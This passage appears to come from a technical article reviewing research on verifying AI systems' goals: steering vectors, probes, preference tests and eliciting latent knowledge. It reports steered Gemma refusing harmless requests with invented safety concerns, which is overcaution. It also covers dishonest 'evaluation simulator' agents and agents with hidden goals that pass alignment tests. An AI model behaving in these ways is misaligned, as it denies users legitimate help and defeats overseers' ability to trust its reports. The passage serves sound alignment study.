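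Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B in *Why Steering Works*. As the push grew, the models' tendency towards the target concept rose roughly linearly, then levelled off. Their ability to produce coherent text that fitted the task was highest with almost no push and declined from there. Xu and colleagues suppose the decline occurs because training concentrates activations in a limited region, and later layers handle activations outside it badly. Gilg and colleagues kept to pushes that left Gemma's output coherent. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that some prompt could have produced the same activations, and a certified causal claim would need more than these experiments.

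### What else the vector could be

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, although it wasn't fitted to do so. In Gemma, the gap between the average readings for 500 true and 500 false statements was about 1.9 times the typical spread within a group, compared with 1.27 times in Qwen. When Gemma was prompted to be a compulsive liar, the gap reversed to −1.84 times that spread.

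Gilg and colleagues interpret this as the vector generalising, because they take the default assistant to prefer truth and the liar to prefer falsehood. But the result would look the same if the vector tracked whether a statement fits what the current character would say. They cite Lu, Song and Wang, who found a single axis in another Qwen model that controls both value judgements and fact-checking. Fit with the character would also explain the reversal on harmful tasks, because that reversal appeared at the end of a reply the researchers had written, and a harmful reply suits an evil character. It explains less well why adding the vector to a task's words makes Gemma choose that task.

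Another possible explanation, which the paper discusses at length, is that the vector makes the model comply with whatever character the prompt describes. If so, adding the vector to either task should move the evil character towards the harmful one. Instead, the evil character chose the harmless task when the researchers added the vector to that one. Steering also worked when they moved the character prompt to an earlier turn, with a maximum of 90% instead of 94%, and it worked on default Gemma, which has no character prompt to comply with. I think these results are strong evidence against simple compliance.

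 The researchers concede that they haven't ruled out every explanation involving instructions, or the possibility that the vector simply makes a task stand out.

The vector probably does more than make tasks stand out, since it also affects ordinary conversation. With a push of −5%, Gemma refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify refusing. At +5%, it asserted preferences of its own and turned away work as beneath it, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 65%. Most of these findings fit general approval or willingness, which is broader than "how much the model likes this task". A specification that uses the narrower label would describe the quantity wrongly, even if every inequality in it held.

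### Whose preferences they are

The default probe also partly predicts the utilities of other characters. Gemma's default utilities have a correlation of −0.146 with the evil character's. When the researchers applied the default probe to activations recorded under the evil prompt, its readings had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil character's utilities, which accounts for about 6% of their variation.

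Gilg and colleagues argue that a probe that only predicted the default preferences could not have had a correlation above −0.146 with the evil character's utilities. This is right if the probe's errors are random. But a probe whose predictions have a correlation of 0.867 with the default utilities can reach up to 0.37 with the evil character's if its errors happen to match the evil character's preferences. So the correlation of 0.243 doesn't by itself prove that the probe responds to the character, and the tests that keep the task fixed are better evidence.

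The probes are also biased towards the character they were fitted on. Across 30 pairings of the six non-default characters, a probe's readings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the utilities of the character it was fitted on, but only 0.43 with those of the character whose activations it was reading. Fitting on four characters instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation for a held-out character from 0.49 to 0.71.

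Gilg and colleagues found no special drift towards the default assistant's utilities in probes fitted to a model's other characters. Once they had accounted for the two characters involved, the readings resembled the mathematician character's utilities slightly more than the assistant's. Some researchers picture a single underlying agent that plays all of a model's characters. If that agent had preferences of its own, and they resembled the assistant's, the probes should have drifted towards the assistant's utilities.

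"Gemma prefers harmless tasks" is therefore short for "Gemma prefers harmless tasks when no prompt gives it another character". A proof of the longer claim would not cover what the model prefers after a user types the evil prompt. The default preferences seem fairly stable when harmless wording is added, since the utilities measured after adding "You are a helpful assistant" correlated at 0.975 with the originals.

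A model's apparent preferences can also change when a prompt adds facts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave four models medical cases and asked, in separate prompts, for the probability of illness and for a decision (ill, not ill or defer). From the answers, they estimated how heavily each model penalized a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

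They needed the probabilities because the same decision can reflect different weights on the two kinds of error. If a model gives a patient a 30% chance of illness and still classifies the patient as "not ill", it weights a missed illness less than 2.3 times as heavily as a false alarm. At 10%, the same classification is consistent with any weight up to 9 times that of a false alarm.

The estimated costs matched between 61 and 82% of each model's decisions. The costs that the models reported when asked matched only 24 to 58%, so asking a model about its preferences was a poor substitute for watching it choose. The researchers then tried to predict the effect of two interventions:

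| Intervention | Correlation of predicted with actual effect | Correlation after re-estimating costs from the new decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model which costs to use | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Telling the model the true probability | −0.26 | 0.75 |

Only the middle column is a forecast, because the last column uses costs fitted to the decisions it explains. The forecast for the second intervention failed because it assumed that giving a model better probabilities would not change its costs. With a probability in the prompt, the models acted as if deferring had a higher cost. A preference measured without certain information in the prompt may change when that information is added.

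### Goals in agents

A claim about goals might cover more than preferences between tasks. An agent that acts over many steps also needs some representation of where it is, where it is heading and how to get there. Arghal and colleagues looked for these representations in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model they instructed to walk to a goal square on a grid. Behaviour alone leaves an agent's goal ambiguous, so they also trained probes to recover a map of the grid from the model's activations.

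A small nonlinear probe identified up to 75.7% of the squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe in the same setting. On average, the nonlinear probe placed the goal less than two steps from its true position. Using this probe in the specification would replace w · h with the output of a second network with 1,024 hidden units, so the proof would have to cover that network too.

The researchers then checked whether the agent's moves made sense on the recovered map. On average 82.5% did, compared with about 87% on the true grid. If the agent were acting on the recovered map, we would expect more of its moves to make sense there than on the true grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to reducing a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, more moves made sense on the recovered map than on the true grid, though allowing more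 candidates also lets more moves count as correct.

They could also recover some of the agent's plans. After the model had reasoned in text, a decoder predicted its next move 66.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Before the reasoning, the best decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, against 0.1% for guessing. But intervening on a single layer, at the positions where the probes read the map, didn't change the agent's behaviour. The researchers had to patch all layers at once to get an effect.

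The map shows where the goal square is, a fact the prompt supplies, but it doesn't show that the model values reaching it. A behavioural test came closer to revealing a preference that nobody had asked for. The researchers put a useless key in the grid, and the agent picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, but the probes for maps and plans were not designed to detect such an attraction.

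### Predicting preferences from training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's preferences from the sequence of goals it had trained on. They trained 298 small networks to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one goal and some on two in succession, then gave each a choice between every pair of 24 objects. Training had never rewarded a choice between most of these objects, but the agents' preferences were still fairly coherent. One score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs.

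Their model gives each colour and shape a value and adds up the values of an object's features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until they add up to a fixed target. Suppose, for simplicity, that the target is 2 and all features learn at the same speed. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, red already has a value of 1, so red and ring each gain only 0.5. Red is now 1.5, ring is 0.5 and cross is still 1. Given a black cross and a black ring, the agent should prefer the cross, even though its most recent training rewarded only the red ring.

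The real agents showed both effects. Values from the first stage persisted, and a feature shared between the stages held back the learning of new ones. In the full model, features can also be learned at different speeds, and training on one feature can affect another. With 10 variables per agent and 57 settings shared by all agents, the model predicted preferences better than every alternative Brown and Young tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well. The agents were small image-processing networks, each trained from a single random starting point.

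The 10 variables are part of the predictive model, not the networks, which have 4.8 million weights each. They don't show where a network encodes a preference, but they can help researchers choose which claim to check. For example, the model predicts that an agent trained on red crosses and then red rings does not prefer rings to crosses, although that preference would be the natural assumption.

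## What behaviour alone can show about a goal

Anyone who can use a system can test its choices, and this takes less work than reading its weights. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) gives a set of strong assumptions under which a short test can prove that an agent's goal matches a person's.

### When a short test is enough

In this setting, an agent moves between the states of an environment and receives a reward in each one. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ < 1. The reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features, such as the colour of a grid square. The person's weights are w and the agent's are w′. The agent is aligned if, wherever it starts, its behaviour earns as much of the person's reward as any behaviour could. It is ε-aligned if it never falls short of that amount by more than ε.

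The researchers assume that the agent is rational, meaning it only takes actions that are best by its own reward. They also assume that its reward depends on the same features as the person's, and that the agent answers questions about its values correctly.

It isn't enough that the person's preferred behaviour is optimal under the agent's reward. A reward of zero in every state meets that condition whatever the person prefers, and an agent with that reward could do anything. Brown and colleagues therefore require strict preferences. Take a state, an action that is best there by the person's reward, and an action that is worse. For each action, add up the discounted features the agent can expect to meet if it takes that action and then follows the person's best policy. If d is the total for the best action minus the total for the worse one, the agent's weights must satisfy:

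w′ · d > 0

Each state gives one such inequality for every pair of a best action and a worse one. The weights that satisfy all of them form a region with flat sides, which the researchers call the aligned reward polytope. The tester computes this region once and can use it for any agent.

The number of questions the tester needs depends on what the agent can report. If it can state its weights, one question is enough. If it can only report the reward for a given state, the tester needs at most k answers for k features, because each answer is a linear equation in the weights. If it can only choose between two trajectories (sequences of states), each choice gives an inequality like the one above.

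The proof has a gap when the person is indifferent between two actions. Suppose an agent can deliver a parcel to the door, which is worth 10 to the person, or take it to a depot and leave it with one of two clerks, which is worth 5 either way. The agent values the door at 10, the first clerk at 5 and the second at 14. If there is no discounting and the person's best policy picks each clerk half the time, the depot is worth 9.5 on average by the agent's values. This is less than 10, so the agent passes. But the agent will go to the depot and choose the second clerk, so the person gets 5 instead of 10. The proof assumes that the person's best policy is also best for any agent that passes, and ties can make this false. The proof works if the person has a single best action in every state.

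### Two queries for every environment

Brown and colleagues also describe a test that needs only two queries, however many states there are. It covers every environment with the same states and the same reward for the person, but the tester must be able to build environments.

The tester rescales the person's reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In each test environment, the agent can stay in any other state or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst. The tester allows an error of ε(1 − γ)/2 in each state's reward, which is 0.05 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. For a state worth 0.6 to the person, α is 0.55 in one environment, where the agent must stay, and 0.65 in another, where it must gamble. An agent that does both values the state at between 0.55 and 0.65. If its values are this close to the person's for every state,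 its return, measured by the person's reward, can't fall more than ε below the best possible in any environment.

Li's proof of the utility theorem relies on the same kind of gamble. Two queries are enough only because each one requires an action in every state, so an environment with a million states requires a million actions per query. An agent indifferent between all states may also pass, since the required actions are as good to it as any others. The proof doesn't cover this case because it divides by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero here.

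A tester who can only watch individual actions, and knows nothing else about the policy, cannot verify it exactly. An agent may choose its actions at random, and one that makes a bad choice 1% of the time will pass 100 independent checks with probability 0.37. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of sampled actions can rule out such an agent.

### An example with three options

Suppose a person values each unit of help at 1 and each unit of harm at −3, and wants to know whether an agent ranks three options the same way.

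| Option | Help | Harm | Person (1, −3) | Agent with (1, −1.5) | Agent with (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The person ranks A over B over C, so two comparisons are enough. An agent prefers A to B exactly when its weights for help and harm add up to less than zero. It prefers B to C exactly when its weight for harm is negative. The agent with weights (1, −1.5) passes both comparisons, but the agent with weights (1, −0.5) fails the first because it prefers B to A.

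Passing proves that the agent ranks these three options correctly, but not that it shares the person's weights. An agent with weights (−1, −3) also passes, although it dislikes help. The toy model passes too, with scores of 0, −1 and −2, although it gives no credit for help. Even the agent with weights (1, −1.5) disagrees with the person about other options. For example, if an option has help 0.9 and harm 0.2, the agent scores it at 0.6 and prefers it to A, while the person scores it at 0.3 and prefers A. If the test covers every possible pair of options, only positive multiples of the person's weights will pass.

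Suppose the agent also cares about a feature the person left off the list, such as how much money an option earns for the agent's developer. Let its weights be (1, −3, 10), and suppose A, B and C earn nothing. The agent will answer both comparisons correctly, as well as every other comparison between options that earn nothing. But given a choice between A and an option with help 0.5, harm 1 and one unit of money, it will take the harmful option, which it scores at 7.5 and the person scores at −2.5.

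An unlisted feature can also hide a fault in the listed weights. If A earns one unit of money and the agent's weights for help, harm and money are (1, −0.5, 1), the agent scores A at 1.5 and passes, although an agent with the same weights for help and harm failed before.

Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption. They defend it by saying that a neural network can learn complex features, and that robots can now detect when their features fail to explain a person's input and ask for more. Such detection helps when the person cares about something the agent doesn't represent. But in the example, the agent cares about something the person didn't list, so the person's input would contain no sign of it.

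### The gridworld and driving experiments

In one gridworld, the person's reward was 50 for the green goal square, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue water square. Two comparisons between routes were enough to verify any rational agent with the same features. One tested whether the agent preferred reaching the goal to crossing more white squares, and the other tested whether it preferred crossing white squares to crossing blue ones.

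The researchers also generated random grids and random reward functions. Tests based on the agent's weights, or on its preferences between trajectories, classified every agent correctly. The gap in the proof would rarely matter here, because random weights almost never make two different sets of features exactly equal in value. Some misaligned agents passed the tests based only on their actions in selected states.

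In the driving experiment, the tester had no written reward function, so a program asked for preferences between pairs of short drives and built a test from the answers. When a simulated person answered, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. When the researchers ran a pilot with their own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. They had aimed for a set in which about half the reward functions were aligned, so guessing would have been right about half the time. They labelled each reward function as aligned or not by judging whether a drive it produced seemed reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified, since a reward function can produce one sensible drive and still go wrong in situations that drive never reaches.

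### Different goals behind the same choices

Assuming that an agent is rational lets the tester infer its rewards from its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without this assumption.

Even a rational agent's behaviour leaves some ambiguity about its reward function. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with utilities, but this is harmless. A more serious problem is that two quite different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal in one environment. A tester can resolve this second ambiguity by watching a rational agent in enough environments, as the two-query test does.

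Developers usually can't build every environment, though. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a set of training environments ambiguous between two goals if both goals make exactly the same policies optimal in all of them. The agents that learned to collect keys were trained in a nearly ambiguous setting, because when there are more boxes than keys, an agent that wants open boxes can use every key. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training could produce any agent that behaves optimally in an ambiguous set, it could produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal in other environments.

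Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that more environments can't remove. They represent an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the agent's complete policy π still has to find a pair with p(R) = π, and there are always several. Take an agent that chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C. All of these descriptions fit:

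- It has weights (1, −3) and picks the option with the highest score.
- It has weights (−1, 3) and picks the option with the lowest score. A, B and C then score −0.5, 0.5 and 2.
- It has any reward function at all, and a planner that ignores the reward and always makes these choices.
- It picks the highest score, but its reward is 1 for whatever it in fact chooses and 0 for anything else.

A planner that ignores the reward function can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is, so behaviour alone does not restrict the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy a helper follows on the agent's behalf, there is some reward function for which the helper's shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

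### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The obvious response is to choose the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Suppose the true pair is (p, R). A program for this pair needs only a short addition to apply p to R, which gives the policy π, and then to build the planner that ignores its reward and always returns π. If we write this planner as p_π, then:

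K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Here c is the length of the addition. The same argument works for any other pair (p, R) that fits, including the simplest. So the pair (p_π, 0), which attributes no goal to the agent, is at most c longer than the simplest pair. The pair in which the agent gets a reward for doing whatever it does is also at most a small constant longer than the simplest.

The opposite goal needs an even smaller change. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function and then applies p. Given −R, it recovers R and produces the same policy that p produces from R. Adding two minus signs to a program for (p, R) therefore gives a program for (−p, −R), and the reverse change is just as short. The complexities of the two pairs can differ only by a small constant, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the agent wants something or wants to avoid it.

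These results depend on the programming language, because the true pair could have the shortest code in a contrived language. The proofs require a language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their reason is that a true description of a person has to include exactly how biased the person is. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, apparently by more for chocolate than for wine. The policy shows what people would pay, but deciding how much of this was a mistake requires further information.

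The ambiguity doesn't matter if we only want to predict the agent. The online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares it to two physical theories that make identical predictions, so no data can change their relative probability. But suppose a robot keeps taking a route on which it crashes. Its reward may favour crashing, or it may plan badly. If further training improves its planner but leaves its reward unchanged, the robot will crash more reliably in the first case and stop crashing in the second.

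To choose between such explanations, we need assumptions about what counts as rational or which rewards are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People share many of them, which helps explain why they often agree about what somebody wants. Mazeika and colleagues also relied on one when they fitted a formula to language models' choices. Their formula makes the option with higher utility the more likely choice, which excludes an anti-rational model from the start.

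### What competence reveals when the goal is known

Behaviour is more informative if we already know the agent's goal and want to find out what it believes. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments and cares only about curing patients. One treatment cures 30% of patients. The other works only in patients with a certain gene, and cures them with probability p. An experimenter varies the share α of patients who have the gene and tells the agent α, but not which patients have the gene. The agent should switch to the gene-dependent treatment when αp exceeds 0.3. If it switches at α = 0.5, it is acting as if p = 0.6.

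Richens and Everitt (2024) turn this idea into a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. It applies to tasks with a single decision and a known utility function. The decision must not affect the environment variables the utility depends on, and the best policy must depend on how those variables are distributed. An experimenter can intervene on any variable by applying a fixed function to its value, such as setting it to a constant or changing a yes to a no, and can choose between such interventions at random.

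For almost all such tasks, if the agent has an optimal policy for every mixture of these interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint probability distribution of all the variables that influence its utility. The proof uses the mixtures at which the best decision changes, such as α = 0.5 above, to solve for the probabilities.

The researchers also cover agents that are slightly worse than optimal. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best, its policies determine an approximate causal model. When δ is small, the errors in this model's probabilities are proportional to δ, though the model may leave out weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with a good approximate model can use it to find nearly optimal policies.

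The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but not its average. The condition on decisions is more restrictive, because it excludes most tasks in which an agent acts, sees what happens and acts again. Levine describes a later result by Richens, Everitt and Abel for agents that pursue goals with several steps. If an agent can handle a large enough family of goals, each a chain of n sub-goals, we can work out from its policy how its actions change the environment, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

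As Levine notes, the 2024 theorem doesn't show how the agent represents the causal model internally, or whether it does so at all. The causal model is also expressed in the experimenter's variables, which may not match the agent's concepts.

For our purposes, the main limitation is that the observer has to know the agent's goal. Suppose the agent also dislikes the side effects of the gene-dependent treatment and counts them as a loss of 0.1. It then switches when αp − 0.1 exceeds 0.3, so if it switches at α = 0.5, it must be acting as if p = 0.8, not 0.6. An observer who knows neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs can't distinguish an agent that believes p = 0.6 and doesn't mind the side effects from one that believes p = 0.8 and does, because both make the same choice at every value of α.

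### Training an agent to report its beliefs

A simpler test is to ask the agent. The shortest of Brown and colleagues' tests asks the agent for its weights, but it works only if the agent answers honestly. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced in 2021, is whether training can guarantee honest answers. "Latent" refers to variables that the people asking the questions can't observe.

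Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken signal is honest but not truthful. They use Richens and Everitt's theorem to prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding correct answers therefore rewards honesty whenever the developers can tell which answers are correct.

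The main example is an agent that answers questions about the weather. It reads reports of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and the developers see the same reports. The developers can check an answer about the temperature directly, but nobody has measured the sunshine. If they ask whether the sun was shining, they can only reward the answer that matches their own best guess.

Suppose the developers assume from the temperature that warm days are sunny and cool days are overcast, and this is right for every report used in training. Two agents would then get full marks. An honest agent reports its own best guess about the sunshine. The other, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, works out what the developers would guess and reports that. The two first disagree after training, on a cold, dry winter day when sunshine is more likely under the agent's own model. The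 honest agent answers "sunny" and the simulator answers "overcast".

The impossibility theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. Suppose also that the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that behave optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Then the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

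The proof compares a goal of giving the correct answer with a goal of matching the evaluator. Because the evaluator is always right in training, the same policies are optimal for both goals there, so the training environments are ambiguous between them. The strategy may therefore produce an agent that always tries to match the evaluator. Outside training, the evaluator is sometimes wrong, and this agent repeats the mistake even though its own model indicates the right answer.

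Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent that is optimal in training is dishonest. Such an agent gets more reward by repeating the evaluator's mistakes than by correcting them.

In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues say that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem is narrower because it covers only indifferent strategies, whereas real training methods favour some networks over others that behave equally well on the training data. If developers could show that their method favours honest agents, perhaps because predicting an evaluator takes extra computation, the theorem wouldn't apply to it. But they would need evidence about how training works, since an honest agent and one that simulates the evaluator both get full marks. The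 theorem also shows that a simulator is possible without giving its probability.

The theorem covers questions about variables in the environment, so it doesn't directly apply to asking an agent what it wants. But the same difficulty arises when developers reward an agent for describing its goals in ways they find believable, because an agent that reports its actual goals and one that predicts what developers will believe can earn the same reward.

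### What inspection would have to add

The honest agent and the simulator give the same answers in training, but the honest agent estimates the sunshine, while the simulator estimates the evaluator's opinion of it. The theorem covers strategies whose only data are the agent's policies, the variables the developers can observe and the resulting rewards. A method that also examines activations has more information, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability as future work.

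Reading a model's weights can show which behaviour to test. For example, a simpler network that scores every option at −2 times its harm gives the same scores as the toy model whenever harm is at most 0.5, because help is never below 0.5 in the toy model's options. No test on those options can distinguish the two networks. But someone who reads the toy model's weights can see that h1 becomes zero when harm exceeds help, and will know to check options like that. Given a choice between help 0.5 with harm 0.8 and help 1 with harm 0.7, the simpler network picks the less harmful option. The toy model scores them at −1.3 and −1.4 and picks the more harmful one.

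Reading a language model is much harder, and a probe doesn't automatically solve the problem. Suppose the developers of the weather agent fit a probe for sunshine, using the training reports and their own guesses as labels. Their guesses were always right on those reports, so a direction that represents the sunshine and one that represents the evaluator's opinion fit the labels equally well. To tell which one the probe found, the developers need to test it on cases where the two differ and they know the right answer, or trace how the network computes the quantity. The preference vector in Gemma raises the same issue, since it may track truth or what the current character would say.

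Researchers inspecting a model also have to identify its planner, the computation that turns scores into choices. Even if a probe predicts the model's choices, the model may seek what the probe measures, avoid it, or never use it. In PlaNet, an agent that plans with a learned reward model, the code searches for actions with high predicted reward, so we can rule out a planner that seeks low reward or ignores it. In a single network with no separate search, a researcher would have to find the planner and show whether it favours high or low scores.

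Finally, developers have to be careful about training on what they find. If they reward the agent whenever a probe indicates honesty, the probe becomes part of the evaluator. Being honest and satisfying the probe may then be two more goals that agree throughout training and diverge afterwards. A probe not used in training avoids this problem, though it can still be wrong for other reasons.

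## Connecting representations to what they are supposed to mean

After finding the right quantity in a network and showing that the network seeks high values of it, a researcher still has to establish what the quantity stands for. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose only goal is to drop off a pizza. Its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. A proof that the drone always flies to the point labelled "destination" would still be correct.

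### A harm reading that is sometimes wrong

The toy model receives harm as a number b. Suppose a program produces b by reading a written description of each option. Let the true harm t be the fraction of the people involved who get injured, which someone could in principle count. The earlier ordering claim is that every option with harm at most 0.1 outscores every option with harm at least 0.5.

Suppose the program underestimates harm by 0.45 whenever a description uses euphemisms. The network then receives b = 0.05 for an option with true harm 0.5 and scores it −0.1. A plainly described option with true harm 0.1 has b = 0.1 and scores −0.2, so the network picks the option that injures half the people over the one that injures a tenth of them. The proof still holds because it is about b, and a b of 0.05 puts the euphemistic option in the low-harm group.

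The error does damage because it differs between options. If the program underestimated every option's harm by 0.45, with zero as the floor, the option with true harm 0.1 would have b = 0 and would still be chosen.

We can recover a guarantee about injuries by adding a second claim:

for every option x: |b(x) − t(x)| < 0.2

An option with true harm of at most 0.1 then has a reading below 0.3, and one with true harm of at least 0.5 has a reading above 0.3. The first scores above −0.6 and the second below it, so the network ranks them correctly. A computer can check this argument, but it can't check the second claim, which is about descriptions and injuries. To support that claim, someone has to collect options with known outcomes and compare those outcomes with the readings. This gives evidence about how often the program is wrong and by how much, but it doesn't give a bound for every possible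 description.

Researchers have tried to include meaning in the formal statement by using another trained network to define the terms. The three attempts below date from 2022 to 2024, and the networks they verified were far smaller than today's language models.

### A second network as the definition

It is hard to write down which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, and if anyone could do it, nobody would need to train a network to detect them. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using a "specification network" g, trained only to detect stop signs. If f is the network that drives the car, the specification becomes:

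for all images x: if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Xie and colleagues' specification language has three parts: a condition on the inputs, a list of which network runs on which input, and a condition on the outputs. To check a formula, a solver searches for an input that violates it. The solver works with equations and inequalities, which can describe several networks as well as one, so Xie and colleagues could build their tool by modifying Marabou, the same verifier that Geng and colleagues used for activation patterns.

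The researchers tested three properties on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The first, a simpler version of the stop-sign claim, was that f outputs class c whenever g detects c. The second required f to be confident in its answers on familiar images, and the third required two networks to give nearly the same outputs. The networks were tiny. In the traffic-sign test of the first property, f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, g had three of 5, and the researchers shrank the images to 16 × 16 pixels.

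On the digits, the verifier ran out of time once and found a counterexample in every other case. On the traffic signs, it found counterexamples to two of the properties and proved the simplified stop-sign claim for every network. These were the only proofs in 2,200 verification tasks, and Xie and colleagues believe they were vacuous. They suspect that g never detected the class at such a low resolution, so the claim had no cases to cover and the proofs probably established nothing about traffic signs. Finding a single image that g recognised would have shown that the claim was not vacuous.

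This method assumes, without proof, that g is correct. If g misses a stop sign, the theorem doesn't apply to that image, and the car can drive past the sign without violating the theorem. If g detects a sign that isn't there, the theorem requires the car to brake anyway, and the verifier may report a fault in f that is really a fault in g. Testing g on labelled photographs that neither network had trained on would reveal both kinds of error.

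A shared error is more dangerous. Suppose we use a specification network, g, to define harm in the toy model, and treat the program that supplies b as part of the system to verify. If g correctly assigns the euphemistic option a harm of 0.5, the verifier will find that the system prefers it to an option with harm 0.1, but if g makes the same mistake as the program, the verifier will find nothing wrong. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply specification networks as references. Even so, people have to label the training data for g. As with the weather agent and its evaluator, a network that predicts the labellers' opinions fits those labels as well as one that detects harm.

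The property about familiar images used a specification network for a different purpose, to define which inputs mattered. This network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input and usually does so badly on inputs unlike its training data. The claim covered only images that the autoencoder reproduced closely. Without this condition, the counterexamples looked like random noise, and the researchers couldn't find one that resembled a digit. The examples they show after adding the condition are much more recognisable. A claim about a language model's preferences needs a similar way to exclude meaningless prompts. If we use an autoencoder for this, we also have to trust the autoencoder, because the claim won't cover a realistic prompt that it reproduces badly.

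### Concepts borrowed from CLIP

A specification network covers one concept and has to be trained. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes many concepts at once from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same 512-dimensional space. The vectors for an image and a caption that fits it should point in similar directions.

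To get a direction for "metallic", the researchers averaged CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". Their specification language, Con_spec, then compares concepts. The statement "wheels > ears" means that an image's vector has a higher cosine with the direction for wheels than with the one for ears. A typical specification is:

for all x in B: if the classifier outputs "truck", then wheels > ears

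Mangal and colleagues regard such a statement as a check that the classifier answers "truck" for the right reasons.

The classifier they wanted to verify was not CLIP but ResNet18, an image network with a representation space of its own. They therefore fitted a map from one space to the other. If w is ResNet18's activation for an image, the map is

z = Mw + d

with the matrix M and the vector d chosen to bring z as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image, on average over the training set. On test images, the map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors.

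Checking the specification is then easy. Suppose z = (3, 1), the direction for wheels is (1, 0) and the direction for ears is (0, 1). The cosines are 0.95 and 0.32. Both have the length of z in the denominator, so we can cancel it and compare 3 with 1. ResNet18's last step, which turns w into a score for each class, is a single linear layer, so all the conditions are linear inequalities in w. A standard solver can therefore search for a w that gives the answer "truck" but makes the cosine for ears at least as large as the cosine for wheels. The solver took at most a few seconds per specification.

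The solver never analyses the layers that turn an image into w. Mangal and colleagues prove that skipping these layers doesn't change the result if the search covers exactly the set of activations that images in B produce. Nobody can describe that set, so they used a box whose range for each of the 512 entries of w runs from the lowest to the highest value among the images that ResNet18 classified as trucks. The box includes every combination of values within these ranges. In the small example, if the first entry of z ranges from 1 to 4 and the second from 0 to 2, the box includes (1, 2), where ears score higher than wheels, even if no image produces both values together.

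#### What held and what failed

The images came from RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes, labelled with 18 attributes such as "wheels", "wings" and "hairy". The researchers treated an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of its training images had it. They paired relevant attributes with irrelevant ones, which gave 522 comparisons, 72 of them for trucks. They then tried to verify only those that held on more than 95% of training images.

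Violations were common over the full box for a class, so the researchers also measured how large each violation could get. For trucks, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > coloured eyes" could fail by a wide margin. Violations were smaller in boxes around only the correctly classified images. The researchers then used patterns of neuron activity to divide each class into about ten smaller boxes, and different specifications held in different boxes. Every specification held in three of these boxes, but each contained only a single point, so the proofs established no more than testing those three images would.

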